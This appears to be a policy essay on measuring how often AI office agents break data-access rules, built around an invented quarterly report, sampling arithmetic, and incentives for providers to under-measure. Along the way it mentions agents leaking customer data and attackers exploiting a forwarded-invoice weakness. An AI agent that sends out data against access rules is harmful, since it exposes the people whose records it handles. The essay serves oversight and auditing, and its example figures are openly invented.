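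In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed laws aimed at disasters. Critical safety incidents under California's SB 53 include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An office agent's ordinary data policy violations would not qualify under either law.

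### The missing denominator

None of these rules requires a report of how much the agent was used. A GDPR notification includes the approximate number of people and records affected, but that measures the size of one breach. The code of practice comes closest to requiring a rate. Its reports must include patterns linked to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses", meaning situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Commission's template for these reports follows the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

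The number of reports can be lower than the number of incidents, because the code lets a company put several similar incidents in one report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had. If the Commission also asked how many test runs and customer sessions the incidents came from, it could calculate one incident rate for test runs and another for customer sessions.

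Data protection authorities could begin with the registers that companies already keep, which must include breaches too minor to notify. Suppose the boiler company's register lists 36 disclosures by its agent in a year with 360,000 sessions, or 10 per 100,000. The company's review of emails found 30 disclosures in 30,000 sessions, or 100 per 100,000. If the review is typical of the year, the register contains about a tenth of the disclosures, but an authority that received only the count of 36 could not tell that any were missing.

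### Rates on YouTube and Facebook

YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. To estimate it, YouTube samples views and has reviewers check the videos against its Community Guidelines. The rate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16% to 0.18%. Because YouTube samples views instead of counting removals, the rate includes views of videos that its automated systems missed.

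Meta calls its equivalent measure prevalence and reports it separately for different policies. Reviewers label a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta samples more heavily where it expects violations. It estimated the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020. For very rare content, such as terrorist propaganda, it has published only an upper limit.

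In 2019 a group of outside experts convened at Yale Law School found prevalence a reasonable measure, but recommended that Meta also publish how accurate its reviewers were. In 2022 the accounting firm EY concluded that Meta had fairly stated its metrics for the last quarter of 2021 under the company's own criteria. Such an audit can detect a miscalculated rate, but it doesn't assess whether Meta's rules define hate speech too narrowly.

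These methods would be harder to apply to agents. YouTube's reviewers can watch public videos, while a reviewer of agent sessions may read private details such as a tenant's illness. YouTube also applies one set of rules to everyone, whereas a reviewer of agent sessions needs the boiler company's permissions and labels to check its agent, and a different set for each other customer.

Estimating a low rate precisely also requires a large sample. If YouTube's range is a 95% interval, a simple random sample would need about 650,000 views to produce a range that narrow. A rate ten times lower would require about ten times as many cases for the same relative precision. Reviewers can often judge a post in seconds, but an agent session may contain 200 tool calls and take longer to review.

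YouTube's violative view rate also reflects how many times people saw prohibited content, because a video with a million views counts a million times. An incidence rate counts a session once even if the agent posts 50,000 customers' records in it, so a company that borrowed YouTube's method would need to report severity separately.

### A model report

The next table shows what a provider could publish about an office agent each quarter. The provider and all the numbers are invented.

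| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Product and period | Office agent, model version 3, July to September |
| Policy | Version 4: the agent must not open, use or send data against the customer's access rules or the user's instructions. Excessive retention is not counted |
| Unit of exposure | Session |
| Traffic covered | 30 million sessions, from customers that allow review and supply their access rules |
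| Traffic excluded | 20 million sessions, mostly from customers with zero retention |
| Sampling | A grader flagged 300,000 sessions. Reviewers read 3,000 of those and 20,000 of the others, chosen at random |
| Violations found | Attempts in 600 of the flagged sessions and 4 of the others |
| Grader errors | Sensitivity about 91% (80% to 97%); false-positive rate 0.8% |
| Reviewer errors | Reviewers caught 46 of 50 planted violations. A second reviewer checked every violation found |
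| Sessions with an attempted violation | 220 per 100,000 (95% interval 199 to 254) |
| All attempts blocked | 145 per 100,000 |
| At least one violation completed | 75 per 100,000: in 60, data stayed inside the customer's organisation; in 15, it went outside |
| Most serious cases | 3 sessions exposed more than 1,000 people each, according to export counts for all covered sessions |
| Forecast before release | 220 per 100,000 attempted, against a forecast of 150 |
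| Previous model | 180 per 100,000 attempted |

The rate comes from weighting each group of reviewed sessions:

flagged sessions: 300,000 × 600 / 3,000 = 60,000

other sessions: 29,700,000 × 4 / 20,000 = 5,940

attempted rate: 65,940 / 30,000,000 ≈ 0.22%

If the provider had published only the grader's flags, the rate would have been 1%, more than four times as high. The four violations in unflagged sessions each represent 1,485 sessions and account for most of the uncertainty about the upper limit.

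The rate of 220 per 100,000 applies only to the covered traffic. If the rate in the excluded sessions is between zero and ten times that, the overall rate is between 132 and 1,012 per 100,000. Readers can work out this range only if the provider publishes the number of covered sessions (30 million) and excluded sessions (20 million), or at least their ratio.

The report includes both attempted and completed violations because one can fall while the other rises. If the next model's attempts fall to 180 per 100,000 but the safeguard blocks only half of them, completed violations will rise from 75 to 90 per 100,000.

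The report shows the forecast beside the result so that readers can judge the provider's methods. Williams and colleagues suggest three checks after a release: whether the forecast missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether it predicted the right direction of change, and how close it came. The invented forecast got the direction wrong, predicting a fall from 180 to 150 when the rate rose to 220. Assuming no change would have been more accurate. A provider that published only its successful forecasts would hide failures like this one.

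Some categories will have no violations, so the provider can't state the error as a ratio. Williams and colleagues handle this by adding half a case to the count and one to the total. Zero cases in 100,000 then becomes about 0.5 per 100,000, which the provider can compare with the forecast. The published report should also give the original zero and its upper limit.

### Incentives to measure less

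A provider that reads sessions takes on reporting work that a competitor avoids by not reading them. In the example, reviewers would have found 31 sessions in which data went outside a customer's organisation. If those disclosures were personal data breaches, the provider would have to tell the customers, and each customer might then have 72 hours to notify its authority. Deadlines under both the GDPR and the code of practice start when a company becomes aware of the problem, so a company that never looks for problems may have nothing to report.

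Regulators could weaken this incentive by promising not to use violations found in an agreed measurement programme as the sole basis for a fine. The company would still have to repair the fault and tell people who were at serious risk. The code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps a little, but it doesn't protect a company from penalties under data protection law.

Companies can also lower a published rate by narrowing the definition of a violation. If the invented provider stopped counting violations in which data stayed inside the customer's organisation, its completed rate would fall from 75 to 15 per 100,000, although the agent behaved no better. Meta's rates have a similar weakness, because the company narrowed its rules on hateful content in January 2025 and some posts that would have counted before no longer do.

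A fixed, numbered policy would prevent unannounced changes. When a provider has good reason to change the policy, it could have reviewers label one quarter's sample under both versions and publish both results. These steps won't correct a definition that was too narrow from the start, so a regulator could set a minimum. The regulator might require every report to count disclosures to the wrong recipient and let companies add other kinds of violation.

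A provider can also find fewer violations by searching less, which affects some figures more than others. If reviewers in the example read half as many sessions from each group, they would find about 302 violations instead of 604. The estimated rate would stay near 220, but its interval would widen. If they stopped reading unflagged sessions, the estimate would fall to 200, and it would fall much further if the provider also switched to a grader that missed more violations.

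A report should include the number of sessions read in each group, and regulators should consider both the estimated violation rate and its upper limit. Reading fewer sessions raises the upper limit, so a company that searched less would look worse if customers or regulators judged it by that limit.

Outside audits are useful because careless reviewers could still produce a low rate from a large sample. Suppose an auditor rereads 300 of the 2,400 flagged sessions that the provider's reviewers called harmless, and finds violations in 15, or 5%. At that rate, the reviewers missed about 120 violations. Each represents 100 sessions, so the estimate would rise by 12,000 sessions, or 40 per 100,000, to about 260 per 100,000. The auditor would need to pick the sessions and label them without knowing what the provider's reviewers had decided.

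Auditors without access to private sessions can do less. When Sheahan and Carroll replayed public chats and hid the model's reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only modestly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. An outsider could therefore check some claims about chatbots without that reasoning, but an audit of the invented report would need real sessions.

### Secrecy and attackers

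A company may object that its number of sessions reveals how well a product is selling. It could publish the rate, the interval and rounded totals, and give exact totals to a regulator in confidence. However, the code of practice lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from published summaries, and a company could use a similar exception to withhold its number of sessions. A reporting rule should therefore list the figures that companies can't remove, including the share of traffic excluded.

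SB 53 offers a partial model for confidential filing. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law but requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. A regulator that collected violation rates in the same way could publish the industry's combined rate and the range between companies. Customers still couldn't tell which company had the highest rate, so confidential filing is better suited to commercial details than to the main figures.

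Publishing could also help attackers if a report is detailed enough. They could do almost nothing with an overall rate of 220 per 100,000, but if they read that the agent leaks data in 30% of sessions with a certain kind of forwarded invoice, they would know what to send. The provider could report that finding to the regulator and affected customers at once, then publish it after fixing the weakness. Waiting indefinitely would be hard to justify, because attackers can test many agents themselves and customers can't protect against a weakness they don't know about.

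### Comparing companies fairly

Readers can still be misled when they compare two accurate reports. Suppose providers A and B use the same policy and equally good graders, but A's customers handle restricted data much more often. The numbers are again invented.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions with restricted data | 20% | 2% |
| Violation rate in those sessions | 1% | 2% |
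| Violation rate in other sessions | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Overall rate | 0.21% | 0.06% |
| Rate if 10% of sessions had restricted data | 0.11% | 0.22% |

Provider A's agent is half as likely to commit a violation in either kind of session, but its overall rate is more than three times as high. Ranking providers by overall rate would penalize A for taking on sensitive work, and might encourage providers to turn away hospitals and law firms.

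Health statisticians face the same problem when they compare death rates in a retirement town and a university town. They calculate what each rate would be if both towns had the same mix of ages. The last row of the table shows the same adjustment for sessions, assuming that 10% involve restricted data, and A now has the lower rate.

A regulator could publish a standard mix of situations, ask every provider for its violation rate in each one, and weight those rates by the mix to compare providers. This would work only if providers defined the situations in the same way, and sessions within a situation could still differ. One provider's rate for restricted data might also rest on so few reviewed sessions that its interval includes another provider's rate. The regulator should then leave the two unranked until the first provider has reviewed more sessions. Each provider's overall rate is still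 worth publishing because it estimates how often violations happened among its own customers.
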